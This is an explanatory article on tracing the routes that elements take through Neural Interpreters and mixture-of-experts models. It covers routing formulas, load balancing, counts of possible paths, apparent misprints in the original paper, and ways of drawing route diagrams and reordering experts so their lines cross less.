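# Computational paths in set-based neural networks: what tracing each element's route shows, and how routes vary across inputs

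## Sets, modules and routes

A computational path is the ordered record of the modules (reusable blocks of computation) that one part of an input passes through inside a neural network. Most networks send every input through every operation in the same order, so such a record would be pointless. Some networks instead take in a set of vectors (lists of numbers) and send each vector through its own selection from a stock of modules. Anyone running such a network can log and draw these selections. *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters* (Gondal, Rahaman and colleagues, 2021) shows the routes for three inputs to the network it introduces, the Neural Interpreter, and reports both variation and similarity among them.

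Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many small sub-networks, are now the dominant choice for scaling large language models, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026). Many working systems therefore produce routes whenever they run.

### An image as a set of 64 patches

Gondal and colleagues trained one of their networks on 32×32-pixel pictures of digits. Each picture is cut into 64 patches of 4×4 pixels, and a linear map turns each patch into a vector. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, had shown that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, classifies images very well when it works directly on patches like these. The network also receives three vectors called "CLS tokens", which correspond to no part of the picture. Training sets their starting values, and a classifier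 predicts the digit from the network's outputs for these tokens. One picture, or sample, therefore enters the network as 67 elements.

A set has no order. In *Set Transformer*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) require a network that takes a set and returns a single answer to accept sets of any size and to give the same answer however the elements are ordered. For a layer that returns one output per element, the matching property is permutation equivariance. This means that f(πx) = πf(x) for any reordering π, so shuffled inputs give the same outputs, shuffled in the same way. A digit classifier also needs each patch's position, which Gondal and colleagues supply separately through a positional encoding for the 64 patches.

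The simplest way to handle a set is to process each element alone and then pool the results, for example by averaging. Lee and colleagues object that this discards information about how elements relate to one another. Self-attention keeps that information. The layer computes three vectors from each element: a query, a key and a value. It compares one element's query with the keys of all 67 elements by taking dot products, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Doing this for every element takes 67 × 67 = 4,489 weights and gives 67 new vectors, one per element. Each patch's new vector can carry information from elsewhere in the picture. For example, the output for a patch that holds a short vertical stroke can differ depending on whether the rest of the picture makes a 1 or a 4.

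The same description applies to text. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a vector. *Translation Equivariant Transformer Neural Processes* (2024) treats the transformer as a permutation-equivariant function on sets, with N tokens in and N tokens out. This description fits less well for models that generate text, which normally use causal attention, where each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points out that this restriction breaks the equivariance. That hardly matters for tracing routes, because each token remains a separate vector with its own place from one layer to the next, so a network can send it to one module and its neighbour to another.

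### Modules, routers and the mixture-of-experts layer

A module is a reusable block of computation that elements can be sent to. The functions in Neural Interpreters and the experts in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are both modules. In a standard transformer, each layer has an attention part, which mixes elements, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each element separately with the same parameters. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward part with several parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, and adds a router.

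The router is usually small. In the standard form that Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out, it multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The k experts with the highest values form the selected set T, and only those experts run. The output of the layer is

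$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its routing weight. Suppose a layer has four experts and the router gives a token the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax turns these into roughly 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the first two experts run and the layer adds 0.64 of one output to 0.24 of the other. Many models apply the softmax after the selection instead, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. The route is identical under both conventions, though the weights along it are not, and a drawing that shows weights as line thickness will differ accordingly.

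Hard routing selects a few modules and gives the rest a weight of exactly zero, usually by top-k routing. Soft routing runs every module and mixes all the outputs by weight. The earliest mixtures of experts, from 1991, used soft routing (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*). They trained smoothly, but each added expert added computation for every input. Top-k routing lets a model have more experts without running all of them on every input. Mixtral sends each token to 2 of 8 experts, GPT-OSS-120B to 4 of 128 and Kimi K2 to 8 of 384. Neural Interpreters combine hard and soft routing by using a threshold to remove poorly matched functions and mixing the outputs of the rest by weight.

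The best number of experts to use for each input depends on the problem. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that sending each input to one expert is attractive when every region of the input space has a single dominant expert, but that mixing is necessary when the best local prediction combines several. In practice, a small number of experts per input, k, tends to work best. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) varied k in a model with 16 experts per layer and got the best average accuracy, about 50%, at k = 2. Using one expert or all 16 gave about 45.7%. The more accurate setting makes routes slightly harder to read, because a route is easiest to read when it has one module per step.

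Two further parts of the design affect what a route means. One is the residual connection, which adds a module's output to the vector that went in instead of replacing it. Herbst and colleagues write the effect of a whole layer as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

where r is the element's running vector at layer l and the two added terms come from the attention part and the feed-forward (or MoE) part. The running vector is what makes it sensible to speak of following one element through the network. It also makes skipping harmless: in a Neural Interpreter, an element that matches no function at some step leaves that step unchanged. And since each step changes the vector only somewhat, routers in neighbouring layers receive similar inputs, as Gu and colleagues note.

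The other is load balancing. Left alone, routers tend to collapse and send most tokens to a few experts, according to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026). The process plausibly feeds itself, because an expert that a token does not reach learns nothing from that token. The common remedy adds a penalty to the training objective. Gu and colleagues give it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

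where N is the number of experts, f_i the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, P_i the average probability the router gives that expert, and α a constant that sets the strength. With 16 experts in perfectly even use the penalty equals α. If everything goes to one expert it approaches 16α.

Training pushes a router to send each token where the model predicts best, but also to use all the experts evenly. Lasy and colleagues argue that the second pressure can work against clear specialisation. A small training batch may contain text on only a few subjects, and the penalty for uneven use then spreads tokens on the same subject across all the experts. Balanced use of the experts is therefore no evidence that they have specialised in a meaningful way, and Li makes much the same point.

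Another remedy, expert-choice routing, reverses the selection by having each expert take the k tokens that score highest for it. This balances the load perfectly, as *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains, but it complicates tracing because a token's route then depends on how other tokens score. Li observes that the method is poorly suited to generating text word by word, and language models have mostly kept to token-by-token routing.

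### Paths and how they vary

When an element visits one module per step, its path is a list of modules. In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) study networks that let an element visit modules in any order. They number the modules and write a path as [i₁, i₂, …], so a patch that goes to module 3, then module 7, then module 3 again has the path [3, 7, 3]. When the router picks k modules at each step, the path becomes a list of k-tuples, which they call a ribbon. A ribbon with two modules at each of ten steps contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, which is impractical to list. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only the highest-scoring expert at each layer. This gives one path per token but ignores the other three experts that process the token in their main model.

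"Paths vary" can mean several things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Variation between elements means that elements of the same sample take different routes. In a picture of a 7, a patch on the diagonal stroke may take a different route from a patch of blank background.

Variation between samples is the difference in paths between whole inputs. The bundle of 67 paths for a picture of a 7 may overlap a great deal or very little with the bundle of 67 paths for a picture of a 2. Gondal and colleagues show this comparison in their three-sample drawing.

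Variation between contexts is the difference in an element's route when the element stays the same but its surroundings change. For example, the word "bank" starts from the same vector in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Attention then mixes in information from different neighbours, so the router receives different inputs and the routes can differ. The same can happen to identical blank patches at the same position in two images.

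Comparing samples cannot show whether a patch's path depends on its own pixels or on its surroundings. Patch 20 usually shows different things in different pictures, so if its path differs between two pictures, either the pixels or the surroundings could be the cause. Distinguishing these causes requires a test that changes only one of them.

### Recorded routes and inferred circuits

The hope behind tracing paths rests on a contrast with ordinary networks, in which every component takes part in every computation and researchers have to work out afterwards which ones mattered. The result is a circuit, which *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) defines as a subgraph of the model's components and connections that is responsible for a task. To find one, researchers usually collect examples of the task, score every connection by how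 much it affects the output on each example, and average the scores. They then keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserves most of the model's behaviour (generally at least 80%) with everything else switched off.

The circuit found for a task depends on the examples used to find it. Rai and colleagues built variants of the same task, for example by changing the syntax or the number of people in a sentence, and found a circuit for each. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit for one also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other. Of 136 pairs, only 43 transferred in both directions; 86 transferred one way and 7 not at all. They also mixed two tasks for which the model uses different mechanisms, arithmetic and remembering which object is in which box. The procedure returned one circuit that scored well on both, so the mixture could not be detected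 from the score.

Another approach is to train a more readable substitute for parts of the network and trace the computation there. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for an 18-layer language model. Their largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. Adding correction terms for a particular prompt makes the outputs match exactly, but the substitute may still reach them by a different mechanism, which is why Ameisen and colleagues call the approach indirect. To check their findings, they perturb the original model and compare its response with the traced graph's predictions. The two generally match, with some deviations.

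The network selects modules as a step in its own computation, so recording a route means saving only a few integers per element per layer. Routing is attractive because, as Cowsik and colleagues write, it "can be analyzed independently of activations", the long vectors of numbers that make ordinary networks hard to read. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, the router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts (Bistras and Johnson, 2026, *The Router Already Knows*). There are about 1.4 trillion possible selections in a single layer, and the log records which one occurred for each token.

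The record is exact only for one run on one system. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one software engine, then passed the same text through a second engine. About 10% of the router selections differed, and 94% of tokens changed experts in at least one layer. Rounding was enough to cause this, because when two experts nearly tie for the last place in the top k, a tiny numerical difference can swap one for the other. Comparing paths between samples or contexts therefore requires a baseline measurement of how much they differ when only the software changes.

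Even with better record-keeping, a route lists only what ran, whereas a circuit is a claim about what mattered to the output, which researchers test against the output. Herbst and colleagues point out that when a router selects an expert, it only gives that expert the opportunity to process a token, and the expert may then output a vector close to zero. The residual connection carries the token onward either way, and the log records the same route.

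The first question is whether paths repeat. Gu and colleagues calculate that a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer has about 10²⁹ possible paths, while a large training run has about 10¹³ tokens. If tokens spread evenly over those paths, almost no two would share one, and each path would be a fact about a single token. The second question is whether paths that do repeat explain anything. To explain something, a path would have to provide information about the element or its processing that the input alone does not, and changing the path would have to change what the network does.

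## How a Neural Interpreter routes each element

At every step, a Neural Interpreter assigns each element a point in an abstract space, and a function processes the element if the function's own point is close enough. Gondal and colleagues took the idea from typed programming languages, in which each function declares the kind of data it accepts. A square-root function, for example, accepts numbers and rejects text. A Neural Interpreter instead learns these types during training, which determines which elements end up near which functions.

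The network is a stack of blocks called scripts. Each script has a set of functions, which it applies in repeated rounds called function iterations. The network trained on digits has one script with five functions and eight iterations. Each of the 67 elements in a picture therefore goes through eight routing decisions among the same five functions.

### Types and signatures

Function number u, written f_u, consists of two vectors. The signature s_u is the function's point in the abstract space, and the code c_u determines what the function does to the elements that reach it. Every signature has length one, so the signatures all lie on a sphere, in 24 dimensions for the digit network.

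Elements get their points on the same sphere from a small neural network, the type inference module. It turns the vector x_i of element i into a type t_i, also of length one. The distance between the element and a function is then

$$t_i = \text{TypeInference}(x_i), \qquad d(s_u, t_i) = 1 - s_u \cdot t_i$$

The dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is therefore 0 when type and signature point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

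The module assigns each element a type using only that element's vector. In the digit network, position enters only through attention, which comes after routing. Two identical patches therefore go to the same functions in the first iteration, regardless of their position or picture. The three CLS tokens start from the same values for every picture, so their first steps don't vary between pictures either. An element's surroundings can change its route only from the second iteration on, after attention has mixed information between elements.

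An earlier paper, *Spatially Structured Recurrent Modules* (Rahaman, Goyal and colleagues, 2020), used the same kind of matching. It gave each module a learned point on a sphere and used a fixed formula to turn each observation's location into another point, so the location determined which modules received the observation. Neural Interpreters replace the fixed formula with type inference, so the routing depends on the element's content.

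### From distance to routing weight

The next step turns distances into routing weights, which Gondal and colleagues call compatibilities. With the cut-off the right way round (the printed version has it reversed), the compatibility C_ui of function u with element i is

$$C_{ui} = \frac{\tilde C_{ui}}{\varepsilon + \sum_{u'} \tilde C_{u'i}}, \qquad \tilde C_{ui} = \begin{cases} \exp\left[-d(s_u,t_i)/\sigma\right] & \text{if } d(s_u,t_i) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

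C̃_ui is the raw score before normalisation, and the sum over u′ runs over all the functions in the script. The model learns σ during training, and σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. The researcher sets τ, the truncation parameter, beyond which a function gets no access. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Take an element at distances 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 from three functions, with σ = 0.5 and τ = 1.4:

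| Function | Distance | Raw score | Routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.2 | exp(−0.4) = 0.670 | 0.80 |
| f₂ | 0.9 | exp(−1.8) = 0.165 | 0.20 |
| f₃ | 1.6 | 0 (beyond the cut-off) | 0 |

Dividing each raw score by their sum, 0.835, gives the weights. Without the cut-off, f₃ would have received about 0.05. The value of σ matters more than the cut-off in this example. At σ = 0.1, f₁ would receive 99.9% of the weight and f₂ almost none, although both would still have access.

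### Which way the cut-off runs

Both the preprint by Gondal and colleagues and the version in the NeurIPS proceedings give the condition as distance *greater* than τ. This must be a misprint, because that condition would send the element in the table only to f₃, its worst match, and would exclude a function whose signature exactly matched the element's type.

The surrounding text also implies the opposite, that a function can access an element only if the distance between the function's signature and the element's type is below τ. According to the caption of the drawing that illustrates matching, functions access only elements whose types lie "in the vicinity of their signatures". The advice on setting τ is that small values limit functions to their immediate neighbourhood, while larger values admit less similar elements at a reduced weight.

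In the 2020 model, a module receives an observation when their similarity, s · t, is at least τ, so "greater than" is correct there. The formula for Neural Interpreters applies the cut-off to distance instead, and the slip seems to have arisen because the inequality sign was not reversed. In one sentence, the paper still describes access as granted when compatibility, described as cosine similarity, exceeds τ. That cannot be literally true of the digit network, which sets τ to 1.4, because a cosine never exceeds 1.

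Even with the sign corrected, the cut-off is lenient. A distance of 1.4 corresponds to an angle of about 114 degrees, so a function can receive elements whose types point somewhat away from its signature. Two random directions in 24 dimensions lie within that distance about 98% of the time, so before training most elements can reach all or nearly all of the five functions, and their routes differ mainly in the weights. Training can make routing more selective by moving types away from some signatures, but an element's list of functions with non-zero weight may still be long and uninformative.

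### One interpreter for all functions

Unlike the experts in an MoE model, the functions of a Neural Interpreter have no layers of their own. They share one set of layers, the interpreter, and each function's code changes how those layers act. The basic component is a linear layer with an adjustable input:

$$\text{ModLin}(x; c) = W\left(x \otimes \text{LayerNorm}(W_c\, c)\right) + b$$

The matrix W and the vector b are the ordinary parameters of a linear layer. A second learned matrix, W_c, turns the code c into one multiplier for each entry of x. LayerNorm puts these multipliers on a standard scale, and ⊗ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose x is (3, 5) and two different codes yield the multipliers (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The shared matrix W multiplies (3, −5) for the first code and (−3, 5) for the second, so the same layer gives different results.

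This means that each function adds few parameters. In the digit network, a function adds 192 for its code and 24 for its signature, out of about 643,000 in total. It also lets Gondal and colleagues add functions to a trained network, because nothing in the design depends on how many there are. They can instead fine-tune only the vectors that control routing and leave the interpreter unchanged. This may work only over a limited range. In *Neural Attentive Circuits*, a follow-up with several of the same authors, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2022) note that Neural Interpreters are only known to work with up to eight modules.

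### Attention within a function

The interpreter makes a copy of the elements for each function and processes the copies in parallel streams. In stream u, elements exchange information through self-attention, with the routing weights acting as a mask. The paper prints the attention weight as

$$W_{uhij} = \frac{\tilde W_{uhij}}{\varepsilon + \tilde W_{uhij}}, \qquad \tilde W_{uhij} = C_{ui}\, C_{uj} \left[\text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_{uhi} \cdot k_{uhj}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}\right)\right]$$

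W_uhij is the weight on the information element i receives from element j, and W̃_uhij is that weight before normalisation. The index h numbers the attention heads, which compute attention separately and in parallel. The query q_uhi and the key k_uhj come from ModLin layers that use the code c_u, and d_key is the number of entries in a key. The softmax runs over all elements j.

The product C_ui C_uj is zero unless both elements have access to function u. If one patch has access only to f₁ and another only to f₂, they cannot exchange information directly in that iteration. A third patch with access to both functions could take in information from both patches and pass it on in a later iteration. Routing in a Neural Interpreter therefore affects which elements can interact, whereas in an MoE layer it affects only the feed-forward step. Elements with access to the same function may still exchange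 little information, because the softmax weight between them may be close to zero.

The denominator in the printed formula looks like a second misprint. If ε is one millionth, masked weights of 0.30 and 0.01 both become almost exactly 1, which erases the difference that attention computed. If the denominator were a sum over all elements j, two such weights would become 0.97 and 0.03. Rahaman and colleagues use such a sum to normalise the corresponding mask in *Neural Attentive Circuits*. With this sum, C_ui appears in every term of the fraction and nearly cancels out. What an element takes in then depends on the other elements' weights for the function, and its own weight has to be applied afterwards.

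It does so in the next two equations. Attention and a small feed-forward network (ModMLP, a few ModLin layers with a nonlinear function between them) together form what Gondal and colleagues call a line of code:

$$\tilde a_{ui} = \text{ModAttn}\left(\{\text{LayerNorm}(x_{uj})\}_j;\, c_u, \{C_{uj}\}_j\right), \qquad a_{ui} = x_{ui} + C_{ui}\,\tilde a_{ui}$$

$$\tilde b_{ui} = \text{ModMLP}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(a_{ui});\, c_u\right), \qquad y_{ui} = a_{ui} + C_{ui}\,\tilde b_{ui}$$

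Here x_ui is the copy of element i in stream u, and ModAttn is the masked attention followed by a final ModLin layer. ModAttn computes a change, ã_ui, which the network scales by the routing weight C_ui and adds to the copy to give a_ui. The feed-forward network then computes a second change, b̃_ui, which is scaled and added in the same way to give the output y_ui. If C_ui is zero, the copy leaves the stream unchanged.

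### Combining the streams

Finally, the interpreter merges the streams into one new vector per element:

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_u C_{ui}\, \left(\text{LOC}_{n_l} \circ \dots \circ \text{LOC}_1\right)\left(\{x_j\}_j;\, c_u, \{C_{uj}\}_j\right)$$

LOC is a line of code, n_l is the number of lines in the interpreter, and ∘ means that each line runs on the output of the one before. The vector x_i is the element before the iteration, and y_i is the element after it. All the lines use the same codes and routing weights, so more lines make the computation deeper without adding routing decisions.

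The routing weight appears in this sum as well as inside each line of code, and writing out the case of a single line, which the digit network uses, shows the effect:

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_u C_{ui}\, x_i + \sum_u C_{ui}^2 \left(\tilde a_{ui} + \tilde b_{ui}\right)$$

The middle term adds nearly a second copy of x_i to any matched element, since its weights sum to almost one. This lengthens the vector without changing its direction. The last term contains everything the functions contribute, and its weights are squared. For the element in the table, 0.80 and 0.20 become 0.64 and 0.04. If the two functions produce changes of similar size, f₁ has about 16 times the effect of f₂, although its routing weight is only four times as large. Using the compatibilities as a direct measure of influence therefore overrates the weaker functions.

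### Elements that match nothing

Suppose instead that the element lies at distances 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8. All three exceed the cut-off of 1.4, so every raw score is zero. The normalisation divides 0 by ε and gives 0, so every term in the sum over functions is zero and y_i = x_i. Gondal and colleagues present this as a useful property because it lets a signal pass through the interpreter without interference.

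An element that matches no signature has no effect on the other elements, because its zero weight masks it out of their attention. Its own vector also stays unchanged, so type inference gives it the same type in the next iteration, where it is compared with the same signatures and again matches none. The element therefore stays inactive until the script ends. The digit network has only one script, so a patch that matches nothing at the first iteration has no influence on the answer.

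With five random signatures and τ = 1.4, the chance that a random type matches none of them is below one in a hundred million. Unmatched elements should therefore be rare unless training produces them or the researcher chooses a much smaller τ.

### Iterations and scripts

One function iteration consists of type matching followed by the interpreter. A script runs the iteration n_i times, and the whole network runs n_s scripts in sequence:

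$$\text{Script} = \underbrace{\text{FnIter} \circ \dots \circ \text{FnIter}}_{n_i \text{ times}}, \qquad \text{NeuralInterpreter} = \text{Script}_{n_s} \circ \dots \circ \text{Script}_1$$

Every iteration in a script uses the same type inference module, signatures, codes and interpreter. But the vectors change between iterations, so the types and routes can change too. An element may go mostly to f₂ in the first iteration, mostly to f₄ in the second, and back to f₂ in the third.

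Repeating an iteration makes the network deeper without adding parameters. The digit network has about a third as many parameters as an eight-layer vision transformer (643,000 against 1.8 million) and is nearly as accurate. On photographs of house numbers, it classifies 96.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.3% for the transformer.

A new script, by contrast, has its own parameters for every component. Function 2 in the first script shares no parameters with function 2 in the second, so a record of a path has to note the script as well as the function. Gondal and colleagues trained networks on visual puzzles and compared several ways of dividing 16 iterations among scripts. Two scripts of eight iterations each worked best. A path through such a network has 16 steps and draws on two separate sets of five functions.

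### Why a path is a partially ordered set

Gondal and colleagues define a computational path as a partially ordered set of functions, meaning that some functions come before others but some pairs have no order. Suppose an element has access to f₁ and f₃ in the first iteration, to f₃ alone in the second, and to f₂ and f₅ in the third. Both functions in the first iteration act before the one in the second. But f₁ and f₃ have no order within the first iteration, because they work on separate copies of the element at the same time.

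The example also contains f₃ twice. A set cannot contain the same member twice, so each entry must stand for the use of a function at a particular iteration. Gondal and colleagues are referring to such repeats when they describe the sharing of weights in depth. Cowsik and colleagues would call such a path a ribbon, but its width can change at each step, from no functions to all five. The definition leaves out how much weight each function receives, so an element split 0.80 to 0.20 between two functions has the same partially ordered set as one split evenly.

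How many paths are possible depends on what one records. If the record keeps only the function with the highest weight at each iteration, an element in the digit network has five options at each of eight steps:

$$5^8 = 390{,}625$$

If any subset of the five functions may act, there are 2⁵ = 32 options per step, including the empty one:

$$32^8 = 2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

The second figure is slightly too high because an element that matches nothing stays unmatched for the rest of the script. Excluding sequences that break this rule leaves about 8.8 × 10¹¹.

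These counts affect what a repeated path can mean. The digit training set has 193,257 pictures of 67 elements each, or about 12.9 million elements. Under the simpler record, there are at least 33 times as many elements as possible paths, so repeated paths are unsurprising because many elements must share a path even if the routing is arbitrary. Under the fuller record, there are tens of thousands of possible sets for every element, so repeated paths are potentially informative because all the paths could in principle differ.

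### When every element goes everywhere

Routing can also fail by making all paths identical. If training moves every signature and every type to the same point on the sphere, all distances become zero. Each of the five functions then receives every element with a weight of 0.20, and every path contains every function at every step. Gondal and colleagues call this failure "collapse". MoE models commonly have the opposite problem, in which the router sends most tokens to a few experts.

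Their remedy is to freeze the signatures, setting them to random values at the start and never training them. Random signatures in 24 dimensions are spread out, roughly perpendicular to one another. Type inference can still learn, and it has to give different elements different types to use the functions selectively. The module loses little flexibility because it can still move the types towards the signatures.

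Freezing the signatures encourages varied routes but doesn't guarantee them. A type midway between five perpendicular signatures is about 0.55 from each. If type inference gave every element that type, each element would still go to all five functions with equal weight once more. Only the training objective discourages this, and only if varied routing helps the network predict.

The follow-up, *Neural Attentive Circuits*, uses a related design in which signatures determine which modules can communicate with each other. Rahaman and colleagues observed that training pulled all the learned signatures to the same value, which connected every module to every other. To prevent this, they kept the signatures trainable but added a penalty that pushes the pattern of connections towards a chosen sparse graph. On a small version of the ImageNet photo collection, a model with frozen signatures classified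 58.3% of images correctly, while models with learned signatures and the penalty classified between 60.3% and 60.8% correctly.

Whether signatures are learned or frozen seems to matter less for Neural Interpreters themselves. On digits, networks with frozen signatures did at least as well as those with learned ones. On the visual puzzles, the best network had frozen signatures in three of the six test conditions and learned signatures in the other three.

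## How a route diagram is drawn, and what the drawing leaves out

A route diagram begins as a table of routing weights. For one picture, the digit network produces 67 × 8 × 5 = 2,680 weights, one for each combination of element, iteration and function. Language models produce the same kind of table. *MoEXViz* (Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a browser-based viewer for MoE models. Recording functions attached to the routers of three open models save the selected experts, their routing weights, and the router's scores for all experts, including those outside the top k, for every token at every layer.

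Some models need extra columns. JetMoE-8B routes tokens in both the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, and Raman and colleagues record these two selections separately. DeepSeek-MoE-16B sends every token through two shared experts, plus six that the router selects for that token. A diagram of only the router's selections leaves out the shared experts.

A route diagram usually shows the table as a column of nodes for each step, with one node per module. A line joins the module an element uses at one step to the module it uses at the next. In the drawing by Gondal and colleagues, each coloured dot is a function, functions of the same colour share parameters, and thicker lines mean higher compatibility.

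### What a line stands for

Lines had a more literal meaning in an earlier set of drawings, where each one stood for an actual transfer from one block of features to another. *Context-Aware Multipath Networks* (Tissera, Kahatapitiya and colleagues, 2019) introduced CAMNet, an image network with several parallel blocks in each layer. Each block computes a separate contribution to every block in the next layer, and a gate between 0 and 1 scales each contribution. The drawings show the gates as blue lines of varying width and shade each block red according to its average activation, as a share of the total for its layer. CAMNet routes whole images, so each drawing shows one route for the entire picture.

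Neural Interpreters and MoE models assign a routing weight to each visit an element makes to a module, but none to the connections between modules. Suppose an element goes to f₁ and f₃ in one iteration and to f₂ and f₅ in the next. The diagram needs four lines to join the first pair of modules to the second. But the network adds the outputs of f₁ and f₃ to the element's vector before the next iteration, so f₂ and f₅ both receive the same sum. The line from f₁ to f₂ therefore shows only the order of the visits. Whoever draws the diagram must also choose whether the line's thickness represents the weight at f₁, the weight at f₂, or some combination of the two.

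### Thinning the lines

Drawing every line quickly becomes impractical. If an element in the digit network has access to all five functions throughout, it needs 25 lines between each pair of iterations, or 175 in total. A picture with 67 such elements needs 11,725 lines.

One solution is to draw low-weight lines thin and faint. Another is to remove every line below a cut-off, which works well when a few modules have most of the weight but badly when the weights are even. For example, if a layer weights eight experts equally, each gets 0.125, so a cut-off of 0.15 would remove all eight.

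The most drastic solution is to keep only the module with the highest weight at each step. This gives a single top-1 path per element, but it discards how close the other modules came:

| Element | Weight on f₁ | Weight on f₂ | Top-1 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | f₁ |
| B | 0.51 | 0.49 | f₁ |
| C | 0.49 | 0.51 | f₂ |

Elements A and B get the same top-1 record although the network treats them quite differently, while C gets a different record from B despite having almost identical weights. Even the small numerical differences caused by a change of software could be enough to move B from one path to the other.

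Gu and colleagues make this reduction so that statistics about paths are well defined. It omits more of the computation when more experts are active. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, draw 500 top-1 paths through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer. The drawing leaves out seven of the eight experts that process each token in each layer. If the eight weights add up to one, the expert it keeps could have barely more than an eighth of the weight.

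The alternative is to draw the full ribbon, but one token's ribbon in this model contains 8⁴⁸ paths, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Cowsik and colleagues note that the paths in a ribbon can be weighted by their probabilities. This gives a way to check how well the top-1 path represents the rest. If a ribbon has ten steps with two modules each, and the weights are 0.95 and 0.05 at every step, the top-1 path has 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the total weight. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it has about 0.6%. A top-1 path can therefore be a fair summary of one element's processing and a very poor one of another's, and the drawing doesn't show the difference.

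### Individual elements, totals and coloured patches

A diagram can also combine the routes of many elements. Cowsik and colleagues draw the total flow of image patches through their networks, with one column of circles per step. Each circle represents a module, and its size is proportional to how often patches use that module at that step. Modules that no patch uses at a step have no circle.

Totals show which modules are busy, but they do not preserve paths. Suppose 50 elements take the path [1, 2, 3] and 50 take [4, 2, 5]. The drawing has two lines of 50 going into module 2 and two lines of 50 coming out. It would look the same if the elements had taken [1, 2, 5] and [4, 2, 3]. Giving each path its own colour or drawing one element at a time would distinguish the two cases. Raman and colleagues draw one token at a time, animating its route layer by layer. They point out that other MoE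 viewers tend to use static summaries or show one layer at a time, which breaks up the route. They have not yet tested their viewer on users, so it is unclear how well people can read routes from it.

Another option is to leave out the modules and colour the input instead. Cowsik and colleagues colour each patch of a photograph, or each token in a text, by how common its path is. This shows where in the picture the elements on each path lie, which a node-and-line drawing does not. But the colour represents only frequency, so two paths that are about equally common get similar colours even if they share no modules. Two paths that differ at a single step can get very different colours if one is common and the other rare.

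### Why expert numbers tangle the lines

In most MoE models, each layer has its own experts, numbered arbitrarily, so expert 3 in one layer has no connection to expert 3 in the next. Renumbering the experts in a layer and reordering the router's outputs to match gives exactly the same model. There are about 2 × 10¹³ ways to number the experts in a layer of 16.

If the drawing places experts in numerical order, a group of tokens that stays together through the whole model may still jump up and down the page at every layer. With many groups, the lines cross so often that no pattern is visible. Ye and colleagues suspect that this is a main reason researchers have paid little attention to routes across many layers.

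Neural Interpreters avoid the problem within a script because every iteration uses the same functions. The networks of Cowsik and colleagues also avoid it because all their steps share one pool of modules. In drawings of these networks, a line from module 3 to module 7 represents a real change of module.

### Reordering the experts

Ye and colleagues untangle their drawing by moving the experts within each column. They use a standard method for graphs arranged in layers, which Sugiyama, Tagawa and Toda published in 1981. It has four steps:

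1. Count how many tokens move between each pair of experts in neighbouring layers.
2. Place the experts in each layer in a starting order, based on how often tokens use them.
3. Sweep forward through the layers, moving each expert to the average position of the experts its tokens came from, weighted by the number of tokens.
4. Sweep backward in the same way, using the experts its tokens go to next.

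The weighted average is known as a barycentre. If n_ij tokens move from expert i to expert j, the forward sweep gives expert j the position

$$\text{pos}(j) = \frac{\sum_i n_{ij}\,\text{pos}(i)}{\sum_i n_{ij}}$$

Suppose experts A, B and C are at positions 1, 2 and 3 in one layer, and the next layer has P, Q and R in that order:

| Expert | Tokens from A | Tokens from B | Tokens from C | New position |
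|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Q | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |

The new order is Q, R, P. If each token has its own line, this reordering reduces the number of crossings from 178 to zero. Reordering rarely removes every crossing in real models, and finding the order with the fewest crossings is too slow for large graphs, so the sweeps only approximate it. Ye and colleagues report that a single pass gives a stable layout.

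The figure has three panels, each showing a different use of the token ":". In one it introduces a type in Python code, in another it introduces a list or statement, and in the third it separates hours from minutes. All three panels share one layout, computed from the tokens of all three categories together. The three uses form visibly different bundles.

Fitting a layout to each category separately would make this comparison misleading. If most Python colons went through expert 17 in some layer and most time separators through expert 90, separate layouts could put both experts at the top of their columns, and the panels would look alike although the routes differed. Similar routes could also look different, because small differences in the counts could change the order of the experts. Separate fitting would also remove as many crossings as possible from each panel, making every category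 look more orderly than it does in a shared layout.

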